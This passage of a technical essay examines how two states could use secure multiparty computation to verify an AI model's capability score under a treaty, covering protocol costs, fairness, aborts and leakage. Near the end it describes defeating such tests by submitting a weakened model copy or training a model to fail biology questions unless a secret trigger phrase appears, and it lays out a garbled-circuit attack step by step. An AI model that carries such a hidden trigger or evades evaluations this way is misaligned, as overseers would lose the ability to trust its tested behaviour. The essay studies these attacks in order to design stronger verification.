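| GPT2-base, preparation | 160 s | 274 s | 1.7 |
| GPT2-base, main phase | 9.7 s | 39.3 s | 4.0 |

Malicious security made each test take about 1.8 times as long, counting both phases. Traffic in the main phase grew more, fourfold for BERT-base and almost sevenfold for GPT2-base. The time ratios were much the same on a slower network of 400 megabits per second.

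Mosformer's headline claim, that it is faster than several semi-honest systems despite providing malicious security, holds for its main phase. On BERT-base, that phase took 59 seconds, while BumbleBee, a semi-honest system for two parties, took 185. But BumbleBee has no separate preparation phase. Including preparation, Mosformer took 607 seconds, more than three times as long as BumbleBee. The two systems also protect against different things, since BumbleBee does not need a third server.

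Older results point to a similar ratio. In *FALCON*, Wagh, Tople and colleagues (2020) also used three servers with at most one cheater. They ran VGG16, a network with 138 million parameters, on small photographs. Over a fast local network, one photograph took 0.79 seconds with semi-honest security and 2.89 seconds with malicious security, and traffic rose from 13.5 to 90.1 megabytes. Across all their networks, they report that malicious security took around three times as long.

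Measurements taken five years apart on different models agree fairly well. A group of three states in which at most one cheats could expect the upgraded protocol to need two to four times the resources of the semi-honest one.

### Adding it with two parties and a dealer

In *SHARK* (Gupta, Chandran and colleagues, 2025), which withstands parties that deviate, the dealer also attaches authentication data to the keys.

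Xue and colleagues estimate the overhead of this approach with a performance model of SHARK's family of protocols. For one run of BERT-base on a local network, the time rises from 18.8 to 43.9 seconds and the key material from 17.1 to 37.6 gigabytes, so both a little more than double.

Delivering the keys takes 37.6 of the 43.9 seconds, which leaves 6.3 seconds for everything else. If the link carries the semi-honest keys at the same speed, delivering them takes 17.1 seconds and leaves 1.7 seconds for the rest. On this calculation, the upgrade makes the work after delivery almost four times slower, similar to the slowdown in Mosformer's main phase.

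Newer designs are reducing this overhead. *LightShark* (Zeng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a system 1.5 to 2.7 times faster than SHARK, with two-thirds less communication on BERT-base. It adapts Grotto, a method that had already halved the size of semi-honest keys. Semi-honest systems can use such savings too, so a faster malicious protocol does not necessarily narrow the performance gap between the two kinds of security.

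Xue and colleagues propose a different shortcut, which is to put a small protected module beside the graphics chip in each state's machine. The modules act as the dealer and generate the keys locally, so nobody has to deliver them. In their performance model, BERT-base takes 3.8 seconds with malicious security and 1.4 seconds with an earlier semi-honest version of the module.

This would be of limited use to two rival states. The modules see the secret inputs, and Xue and colleagues acknowledge that function secret sharing then gives no formal secrecy beyond what a module could provide by doing the calculation directly. The security proof also does not cover physical attacks on the modules. Each state would have to trust a module in the other's building, as with a TEE.

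### Removing the dealer

The low ratio for SHARK's family depends on the dealer. State A and State B would need to produce the material the dealer supplies themselves, which adds large overhead to two-party protocols. In October 2025, Cheng and colleagues described maliciously secure two-party inference for transformers as an open challenge, and they count systems with a dealer separately.

Chen and colleagues give an idea of the difference by comparing Conan, which protects only against the server, with Overdrive, a general-purpose protocol that withstands deviation by either party and needs no dealer. On a seven-layer neural network for classifying tiny images, Conan took about 44 seconds per image over a local network with a single processor thread. Overdrive took 67 times as long with eight threads, about 49 minutes, and moved 164 times as much data.

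Overdrive dates from 2018, and a specialised protocol could do much better today. But the comparison also understates the slowdown in one respect, because Conan already protects against one of the parties. A fully semi-honest protocol would probably have been faster.

The multiplications explain much of the extra work. To prepare one semi-honest Beaver triple (a, b, c), the states need shares of one product of secret numbers, ab. Authenticated shares require a tag for each number in the triple, and each tag is another secret product:

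key × a, key × b, key × c.

The states also sacrifice a second triple (a′, b, c′) to check the first. This adds three secret products, one for a′b and one each for the tags on a′ and c′, bringing the total to seven, compared with one in the semi-honest protocol. Real protocols reduce this work somewhat because the key is the same every time, but they also need checks on the oblivious transfers that produce the products.

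*Private Speech Classification with Secure Multiparty Computation* (2020) shows the same difference in two real protocols. MASCOT prepares authenticated triples for two parties that may deviate from the protocol. Its semi-honest counterpart, SEMI, is MASCOT without the tags, the consistency checks, the oblivious-transfer checks and a step that repairs partial leaks.

Three servers with an honest majority avoid nearly all of this. In the scheme the speech study used, each server sends one number to one other server for each multiplication, without oblivious transfer or homomorphic encryption. The servers already hold the copies needed for checking, so malicious security adds relatively little overhead.

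Two parties have to create that redundancy themselves. If malicious security reportedly adds little overhead to a two-party system, the states should check whether a dealer, a helper or a protected chip is doing the preparation for them.

Recent work has begun to make dealer-free keys practical. *Actively Secure Two-Party Function Secret Sharing with Dynamic Cross-Phase Verification* (Xue, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents VeriFSS, which lets two parties generate and check the keys together. The checked keys are 5.4 percent larger than semi-honest ones made without a dealer. A typical key takes 5.7 milliseconds to generate and 3.3 to check.

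Even this short time adds up, because a model needs a huge number of keys. The seven-layer image network in the Conan tests has about 173,000 ReLUs. If each needed just one such key, and the states made the keys one after another, preparing for a single image would take 26 minutes. Batches and parallel machines would shorten this, but VeriFSS has not yet run a whole language model.

VeriFSS also leaks a little information. In one type of simulated attack, the check detected the attack in 105 of 200 trials, exactly those in which one secret bit was 1. The security definition for VeriFSS explicitly allows this selective failure. The bit is part of a secret position inside the key. That position usually serves as a mask, so knowing part of it reveals something about the number it hides.

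*KORD* (2026) uses special hardware to speed up key generation. An earlier dealer-free method took 38 milliseconds to 7 seconds per operation, even on one machine, and needed 154 to almost 39,000 messages. KORD needs a single round, with messages of at most 512 bytes. Its speed comes from paired chips that certify each other, so it brings back the question of who made the chips and who can open them.

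### What distance adds

All the ratios so far come from machines on fast networks, usually in one building. Two states might each prefer to keep their machines in their own territory, and then the number of message rounds matters as much as the amount of data.

Mosformer needed about 5,300 rounds of communication to run the original 2017 transformer design. If each round took a tenth of a second, a plausible delay between Washington and Beijing, the machines would spend almost nine minutes waiting for messages, and faster chips would not shorten the wait. On Mosformer's slower test network, which had a delay of 4 milliseconds, the same number of rounds would take about 20 seconds.

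Comparisons are a major source of these rounds. Wang and colleagues point out that Asterisk, the helper-assisted protocol on which they build, needs

2⌈log l⌉ + 4

rounds to find out whether a number with l bits is negative. For 64-bit numbers this is 2 × 6 + 4 = 16 rounds. The parties can make many comparisons at the same time, but the next layer of the model has to wait for the results. Wang and colleagues consider this impractical for private inference, where comparisons are frequent.

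A shared building would remove most of the delay, but it would also make it easier for each state to physically attack the other's equipment.

### The price of a treaty test

The measurements give a rough budget for the 5,153 texts on Llama2-7B. The estimate for malicious security is based on two to four times the semi-honest time and 563 gigabytes of keys per text. That key size is the highest that Xue and colleagues calculate for the models they considered, and is 2.2 times the semi-honest amount for Llama2-7B.

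| Way of running the test | Computing time | Keys from the dealer | Time to send the keys at 24 gigabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary run | 4.6 minutes | None | None |
| TEE | 4.6 minutes | None | None |
| Semi-honest MPC | 17.6 hours | 1,300 TB | 5 days |
| Malicious MPC with a dealer | 35 to 70 hours | 2,900 TB | 11 days |

Two governments could easily afford this. Because the texts are independent, the governments could also divide them among a hundred pairs of machines and finish the computing in less than an hour. Cost is therefore a weak argument for semi-honest security for a model of this size. The dealer is the harder problem, because no one has benchmarked a dealer-free, maliciously secure two-party protocol on a comparable language model.

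But Llama2-7B is much smaller than the models that two states would want to test in December 2026. The leading American companies do not publish the size of their models, but DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model from December 2024, already had 671 billion parameters, about 96 times as many as Llama2-7B.

DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token, which greatly reduces the computation in an ordinary run. The choice of experts depends on the question, which MPC must keep secret, so revealing that choice could leak information about the question. The simplest way to hide the choice is to run every expert, but then the model loses the reduction in computation. A protocol could instead select experts secretly, though the selection would also require computation.

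If running time and key size grow in proportion to the number of parameters, and the states run every expert, one text would take about 20 minutes with semi-honest MPC. At that rate, State B's 200 questions would take 65 hours. With malicious security and a dealer, they would take between 5 and 11 days, and the dealer would have to supply almost 11,000 terabytes of keys.

These figures are only an extrapolation. A model of that size would not fit on one H100, and Wagh and colleagues found that computation takes up a growing share of the time as networks get larger. Still, the result suggests that a determined government might be able to run a short test of a very large model, provided each question can be answered in one pass through the model, as a multiple-choice question can.

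Longer answers take much more time because a language model generates one token at a time, and each token requires another pass. At PUMA's speed of five minutes per token, a 1,000-token answer would take three and a half days. Newer systems are faster, but their published times often cover only a single pass over a short text.

Many of the abilities that worry governments also appear only when a model works as an agent, planning, running a program, reading the result and trying again. It may produce 100,000 tokens on one task. Even if MPC took only one second per token, the task would take 28 hours. A model 96 times the size would take about 111 days, and malicious security would raise that to between 7 and 15 months. More machines would let the states run several tasks at once but could not speed up a single task much, because each token depends on the ones before it.

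If the agent's tools run on an ordinary computer, the computer's owner can see the model's commands and infer what State B is testing. Hiding the commands would mean running the operating system and every program inside the protocol too. State A could even infer from the number of steps whether a task was easy for its model, unless all tasks ran for the same length of time.

### Cheaper ways to check State A

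State B might accept less secrecy in return for a faster check. If it mainly fears a false score, it could ask State A to prove the score, or repeat part of the work, without using a full MPC protocol.

Conan's zero-knowledge proof of accuracy took less than 75 seconds for a single input, including the commitment, on the two small image networks tested. Conan's private computation takes about as long on the larger of the two networks over a slow connection, which suggests that a proof is not necessarily much faster than MPC.

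Such proofs take more computation for transformers. Chen and colleagues note that an exponential, a division or an inverse square root can take between 3,000 and 11,000 multiplications when a protocol breaks it down into single bits. Transformers use these functions throughout, whereas the image networks mostly need comparisons.

State A has to see the questions, so such a proof suits only a test set that State B is willing to reveal. State A should commit to its model before seeing the questions. In Conan, the proof also convinces only State B, because State B holds the key for the tags and could have produced a valid-looking record by itself.

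State A could reduce the work by committing to every intermediate step and proving only a random sample. A smaller sample would take less work to prove but would also lower the chance of catching a lie. If State A had to falsify 300 steps and State B checked 1 percent of all steps, State B would catch the lie 95 percent of the time.

But State A may need far fewer. Its model scored 64, so it only has to turn five correct answers into wrong ones to get below the limit of 60. If one false step near the end is enough for each answer, the chance of detection is

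1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%.

This is less than half of the 10 percent that deterred cheating in the most favourable hypothetical covert-security case. If State B also checked the last few steps every time, State A would move its changes to an earlier layer. Sampling works better if a false step forces State A to falsify many later ones, so the design of the proof matters more than the percentage.

Recomputation needs no cryptographic proof of the calculation and has almost no overhead per text. Rerunning the computation for a tenth of the 5,153 texts on an H100 would take about 27 seconds. However, if State A and State B had a machine they both trusted with the weights and the questions, they could run the whole test on it in under five minutes.

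| Method | What State B can conclude | What stays secret | Approximate price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious MPC with a dealer | The score is correct for the weights that State A entered | Weights and questions, if the dealer is honest | 460 to 930 times the ordinary time for Llama2-7B, plus the keys |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The score is correct for the committed model | The weights, but not the questions | Up to 75 seconds for one input to a small image network |
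| Sampled proof | State A probably did not falsify many steps | The weights, but not the questions | Falls with the share of steps checked |
| Recomputation | The repeated answers are correct | Nothing from the machine that repeats the work | The same share of an ordinary run |
| TEE | The agreed program ran on the files that the states supplied | Weights and questions, if the chip is secure | About 1 percent more time for Llama2-7B |

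The TEE offers the most for its overhead, which explains why the pilots with real commercial models used one. A state that rejects it because it distrusts the chip should expect a verdict to take hundreds of times longer, and should accept the additional two- to fourfold overhead of malicious security. Otherwise, it would take on nearly all the overhead of MPC for a score that the other side can still falsify.

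## What can a state still do against a maliciously secure protocol?

If State A and State B use a maliciously secure protocol, neither can alter the score during the computation. A state can still enter a false input, stop the run after seeing the score, or choose inputs that make the score reveal a secret. It could do all of this in the ideal model too, so a security proof does not rule it out.

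### A correct verdict about the wrong model

State A's model scored 64 against the limit of 60. Suppose State A copies the model and trains the copy to remove most of its biology knowledge. It enters this copy in the test, follows every instruction and passes every check on its tags. The copy scores 41, so State B gets the verdict "below the limit". The verdict is correct for the weights State A entered, but State A then deploys the original model.

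State A has not formally deviated from the protocol, because the ideal model allows it to send the trusted party any weights it likes. A trusted party that received the weakened copy would have announced the same verdict. Chen and colleagues make the same point about SPDZ and its successors, which keep the inputs private but cannot ensure that the model's owner runs the model it claims to run.

State B can also choose any input it likes. It could enter 200 questions that any model can answer, such as "What is the capital of France?", and get a "no" for a harmless model.

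### Tying the input to a commitment

The states can change the function to make the test harder to cheat. State A first publishes a commitment to its weights. The function then checks that the weights State A enters match the commitment, and returns "invalid" if they don't. However, checking billions of weights inside the protocol could add a lot of computation.

Conan avoids a separate check by using its tags as the commitment. For each weight x, State A holds a tag M, while State B holds a random number K and a secret key Δ, such that

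M = K + Δx.

If x = 20, K = 40 and Δ = 17, then M = 40 + 17 × 20 = 380, which is 77 on the clock with 101 positions. To replace 20 with 30, State A would need the tag 40 + 17 × 30 = 550, which is 45 on the clock. State A would have to guess the key to produce that tag, as with SPDZ's tags.

State A uses the same tagged weights in the proof of accuracy and in every private query that follows, so it cannot prove the accuracy of one model and then run another. Each layer of a network multiplies a table of weights W by a list of numbers x to get a new list v. State B could check every multiplication, but Chen and colleagues use a shortcut. State B draws a random list a, and State A proves that

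(aW)x = av.

Suppose the rows of W are (1, 2) and (3, 4), and x is (5, 6). Then v is (17, 39). If State B draws a = (2, 3), aW is (11, 16), and both sides come to 151:

11 × 5 + 16 × 6 = 151

2 × 17 + 3 × 39 = 151.

If State A used 0 in place of the 4, v would be (17, 15) and the right-hand side would be only 79. In a 4,096-by-4,096 layer, this shortcut replaces almost 17 million checks with 4,096. The states calculate with tagged numbers, so State B does not see the weights.

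None of this helps if State A commits to the weakened copy from the start. State B could ask for proof that the committed model does as well on public tests as the model State A's customers use. That would expose a generally weak model, but not one that lacks only biology knowledge.

If State A has to commit to a model when training ends, it cannot wait to see what State B plans to test. But it could still produce a strong model and a weak one on the same day and commit to the weak one.

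### From the file to the machine

State B wants to know what State A's machines are running, but a commitment only identifies a file. Scher and Thiergart count "ensuring the correct model is evaluated" among the main difficulties of testing another country's models. They suggest checking that the code and weights tested in a trusted execution environment (TEE) match those used in deployment or training. A separate secure processor could also save snapshots of a chip's memory and compare them with the declared work.

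Recomputation can provide similar evidence. State B picks some of the answers that State A's service gave users, and a trusted machine checks whether the committed weights produce them. As with declared work, a random sample is likely to expose frequent substitutions but not rare ones.

These checks cover only the machines that State B knows about. Cryptography can prove that two calculations used the same weights, but it can't prove that State A has no other weights on a computer elsewhere. Inspectors have to look for such computers by counting chips, monitoring power and network cables, and searching for hidden data centres.

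Even the right weights can produce a misleading score. State A could train its model to fail biology questions unless the prompt contains a secret phrase, much like the backdoors a cheating server planted in the training experiments. The tested and deployed models would be identical, but State A's engineers could still use the model's full abilities by including the phrase. Scher and Thiergart warn that the science of evaluation is still young, and that many important properties of AI systems may remain hard to verify even if the problems of security and authenticity are solved.

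### Seeing the result and stopping

If State B sends its share of the verdict first, State A can read "not below the limit" and switch off its machine before sending its own share. State B then knows only that the run stopped. Lindell and Pinkas (2009), in *Secure Multiparty Computation for Privacy-Preserving Data Mining*, explain that cryptographers relaxed the ideal model to allow this because no general protocol can prevent it when half or more of the parties may cheat.

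The impossibility result comes from *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips* (Cleve, 1986). Suppose the states toss a coin over a network to decide which of two data centres to inspect. State B commits to a bit, State A sends a bit openly, and State B then reveals its bit. The result is the XOR of the two bits. State B knows the result as soon as State A's bit arrives. If it dislikes the result, it can refuse to reveal its bit and blame a crash. If State A then tosses a coin alone, State B gets the result it wanted three times out of four.

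Cleve proved that extra rounds of messages can reduce this advantage but never make it negligible. At every point in the protocol, each state has a default result that it would output if the other quit. At the start the two defaults are independent, so with a fair coin they agree half the time. By the end they should always agree, so the agreement has to increase at some point in between. At that point, one state knows something about the result that the other's default doesn't yet reflect. A cheater can follow the protocol until then, look at its own default, and quit if it dislikes it.

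If the states agree with probability at least ½ + ε in an honest run of r rounds, Cleve shows that at least one such strategy shifts the result's probability by at least

ε / (4r + 1).

With perfect agreement, ε is ½, so the shift is at least 1.2 percentage points for 10 rounds and 0.12 percentage points for 100. The cheater can cause this shift without breaking any cryptography.

The theorem assumes that the honest state must still produce a fair coin toss after the other quits. A treaty can avoid the problem by setting a different rule, such as letting State B inspect both data centres if State A quits.

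Some other functions can be computed fairly even by two parties. *Complete Characterization of Fairness in Secure Two-Party Computation of Boolean Functions*, by Asharov, Beimel and colleagues, gives the exact condition for functions that give both parties the same single bit. The condition depends on the function's table, which has a row for each input of State A and a column for each input of State B. A fair protocol exists if and only if some weighted sum of the rows or of the columns, with weights that add up to 1, is all 0s or all 1s.

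The rows of XOR are (0, 1) and (1, 0). With multipliers m and 1 − m they combine to (1 − m, m), which is never (0, 0) or (1, 1), and the columns give the same result, so XOR has no fair protocol. The table for the AI test does meet the condition if blank answers always count as wrong, because a model that returns only blanks is then "below the limit" on every test and its row is constant.

The protocol of Asharov and colleagues gives each state a provisional verdict in every round. Until a secret, randomly chosen round, State A's verdicts come from running its model on random questions. From that round on, they are real. A state that quits after an unwelcome verdict therefore can't be sure that the verdict was real. But every provisional verdict could require another complete test inside the protocol, so 100 rounds could require about 200 tests. The number of rounds also depends on the function,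 and could be far too large for a function whose possible inputs include every set of weights.

The states might accept partial fairness, which allows a cheater a small advantage. *Partial Fairness in Secure Two-Party Computation* (Gordon and Katz, 2008) shows that this can be achieved whenever one party has few possible inputs or outputs, and a yes-or-no verdict has only two outputs.

### Telling a violation from a crash

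A treaty that counted every abort as a violation would produce false accusations, because computers also fail by accident. If 2 percent of honest runs crash, a programme of 50 tests a year would produce about one false accusation a year. The states could instead repeat a failed run with the same committed weights and questions. Three accidental crashes in a row would happen about eight times in a million if their causes were independent, which would not be true of a bug that crashed every run.

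The timing of a stopped run also matters. Neither state knows the verdict during the long computation, so State A cannot base a decision to quit on it until the final exchange. That exchange requires sending only a few hundred bits, so a power cut could hardly excuse delaying it by a week, even though it could excuse losing a day's computation. The treaty could require both machines to save their work before the final exchange, set a deadline for the exchange, and treat a missed deadline as a violation.

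State A could still claim to have sent a message that State B claims never arrived, and outsiders could not tell whether A was lying, B was lying or the connection had failed. Among larger groups, protocols with identifiable abort address this problem by identifying at least one cheater whenever a run aborts. Ishai, Ostrovsky and Zikas began the systematic study of these protocols, and Baum, Orsini and colleagues explain that the honest parties can then exclude the cheater in future. In *Secure Multiparty Computation with Identifiable Abort from Vindicating Release* (2023), Cohen, Doerner and colleagues still found a substantial performance gap between the best protocols with and without this guarantee.

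A stronger guarantee, called guaranteed output, prevents cheaters from stopping the honest parties from getting the result. The table shows how many parties must be honest for each guarantee to hold for every function. A broadcast channel ensures that everyone receives the same message.

| Guarantee | Honest parties needed | With only State A and State B |
|---|---|---|
| Security with abort | One | Possible |
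| Identifiable abort | One, with a broadcast channel | The honest state knows who cheated but may be unable to convince others |
| Fairness and guaranteed output | More than half with a broadcast channel, more than two thirds without | Impossible for some functions |

### Could neutral states help?

Neutral states could act as witnesses without learning any secrets. State A and State B would encrypt and sign their messages and send them through State C, which would record when each one arrived. If State A missed a deadline, State C could testify to that. State C could also delay or drop messages, so the two states might want several witnesses.

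Guaranteed output requires more of a third party. *Robust and Verifiable MPC with Applications to Linear Machine Learning Inference* (Wang, Dani and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol for several servers and a semi-honest helper. Each server's share has a commitment and an encrypted backup. If a server sends a false share, the others accuse it. The helper checks the accusation against the commitment and publishes the key to the backup if the accusation is valid. The remaining servers then recover the share and continue without restarting.

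With n servers, this works for up to n − 2 cheaters, which means none when there are two servers. If State A cheated and the helper opened State A's share, State B would hold both shares and could read State A's weights. The protocol therefore has to abort when only one honest server is left.

With three servers, the protocol uses a helper to tolerate one cheater, but protocols that assume an honest majority can do this without a helper. Its advantage is that the inputs stay secret even if two of the three servers cheat. It assumes that messages always arrive on time, so the states would first have to agree on how to treat a network failure. The tests used only linear models and a small neural network.

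Finding a neutral state may be harder than finding a protocol. After the Korean War, the two sides set up a Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission. One side nominated Sweden and Switzerland, and the other nominated Poland and Czechoslovakia. If State A and State B ran a protocol with four other states chosen the same way, and State A's two nominees secretly colluded with it, three of the six parties would be cheating, leaving no honest majority. The helper-assisted design of Wang and colleagues does not need an honest majority, but it depends on a single helper that follows the protocol and colludes with no one.

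### What correct answers can reveal

Lindell and Pinkas separate two problems: deciding which functions are safe to compute, and computing them without revealing anything beyond the result. MPC solves only the second problem. Chen and colleagues place model extraction outside the scope of all secure inference protocols based on two-party computation, because these protocols do not hide what someone can deduce from the answers.

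Suppose a very small model multiplies three inputs by three secret weights and adds the results. A state can learn the first weight by submitting the query (1, 0, 0), the second with (0, 1, 0) and the third with (0, 0, 1). The three correct answers reveal the whole model without anyone deviating from the protocol.

A yes-or-no verdict reveals much less, but State B can choose what it reveals. To find out whether the model has learned the code name of a secret military project, State B could enter 59 questions that any model can answer, 140 whose answer key lists an option that does not exist, and one about the code name. The model scores 60 if it has learned the name and 59 if it hasn't, so State B can tell from the verdict whether it has.

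State A can similarly learn about the test by entering a model that answers only questions about anthrax. If the verdict is "not below the limit", the test contains at least 60 questions that this model can answer, so anthrax is probably a major topic. A commitment tied to the deployed model would prevent this substitution.

Limiting the number of tests limits the total leak. After k verdicts, State B can distinguish at most 2ᵏ possibilities, so it learns no more than 12 bits a year from 12 tests. That is far too little to copy the model, but even one bit is enough to reveal whether the model contains a particular secret.

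The states therefore also need to restrict the questions. State B could commit to a bank of 10,000 questions, from which the states jointly draw 500 at random. State B shows these to State A and never uses them again. The states then draw the 200 test questions from the rest. If 2 percent of the bank were unsuitable, State A would have a more than 99.99 percent chance of seeing at least one such question. The code-name test needs almost every question to be rigged, so this check would expose it. The check would also expose a bank full of easy questions meant to produce a false "no".

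State B gives up 500 questions under this arrangement, and some of them may reveal what its experts know. The arrangement also relies on State A to recognise unsuitable questions, and the states would need a rule for settling disputes about which questions are suitable.

### Is malicious security worth its price if the input can be false?

A critic could argue that malicious security isn't worth the delay, because it makes the test two to four times slower than a semi-honest protocol and State A can still get a false "yes" by entering a weakened model. On this view, the states should use a semi-honest protocol and use the resources saved for inspectors who check which model State A deploys.

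Malicious security alone does not give State B a reliable verdict, but inspectors cannot make up for a semi-honest protocol. Even if they established beyond doubt that State A had entered the right weights, State A could flip its share of the verdict at the end, giving State B a false verdict on a genuine model.

Checking the answers would not solve the problem either. Chen and colleagues describe how a server can steal a client's data in semi-honest protocols and still return the correct result. Suppose State A garbles the circuit for a hidden layer whose output is 16. State B enters a random mask, say 73, and State A should receive 16 − 73, which is 44 on the clock. The attack works as follows:

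1. State A prepares the circuit so that both labels for each bit of the mask stand for 0. Whatever mask State B enters, the circuit subtracts nothing.
2. State A receives 16 instead of 44. It now has the hidden value in the clear and can complete the rest of the calculation on its own.
3. In the last layer, State A enters zeros in place of the weights, so the two states' shares add up to zero.
4. State A adds the correct final answer to its own share, and State B receives that answer.

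State B could compare the answer with a known correct one and find nothing wrong, even though State A would have hidden values that can reveal a lot about the question.

The two kinds of protection therefore do different jobs:

| | State A can enter any model | Inspectors have tied the input to the deployed model |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-honest protocol | State A can falsify the verdict by changing either the model or a message, and either state may be able to steal secrets | State A can still falsify the verdict by changing a message, and either state may be able to steal secrets |
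| Malicious security | State A can falsify the verdict by changing the model, but the protocol reveals only the agreed output | The verdict is correct for the deployed model, unless a state aborts |

Even without checks on the inputs, malicious security protects both states' secrets during the test. Its value as evidence about State A's AI depends on the inspectors. State A can get a false "yes" from a semi-honest protocol just by changing one bit in its own computer. If it faces both malicious security and inspectors, it may have to run a second model in secret, which takes chips, electricity and staff that inspectors can look for.
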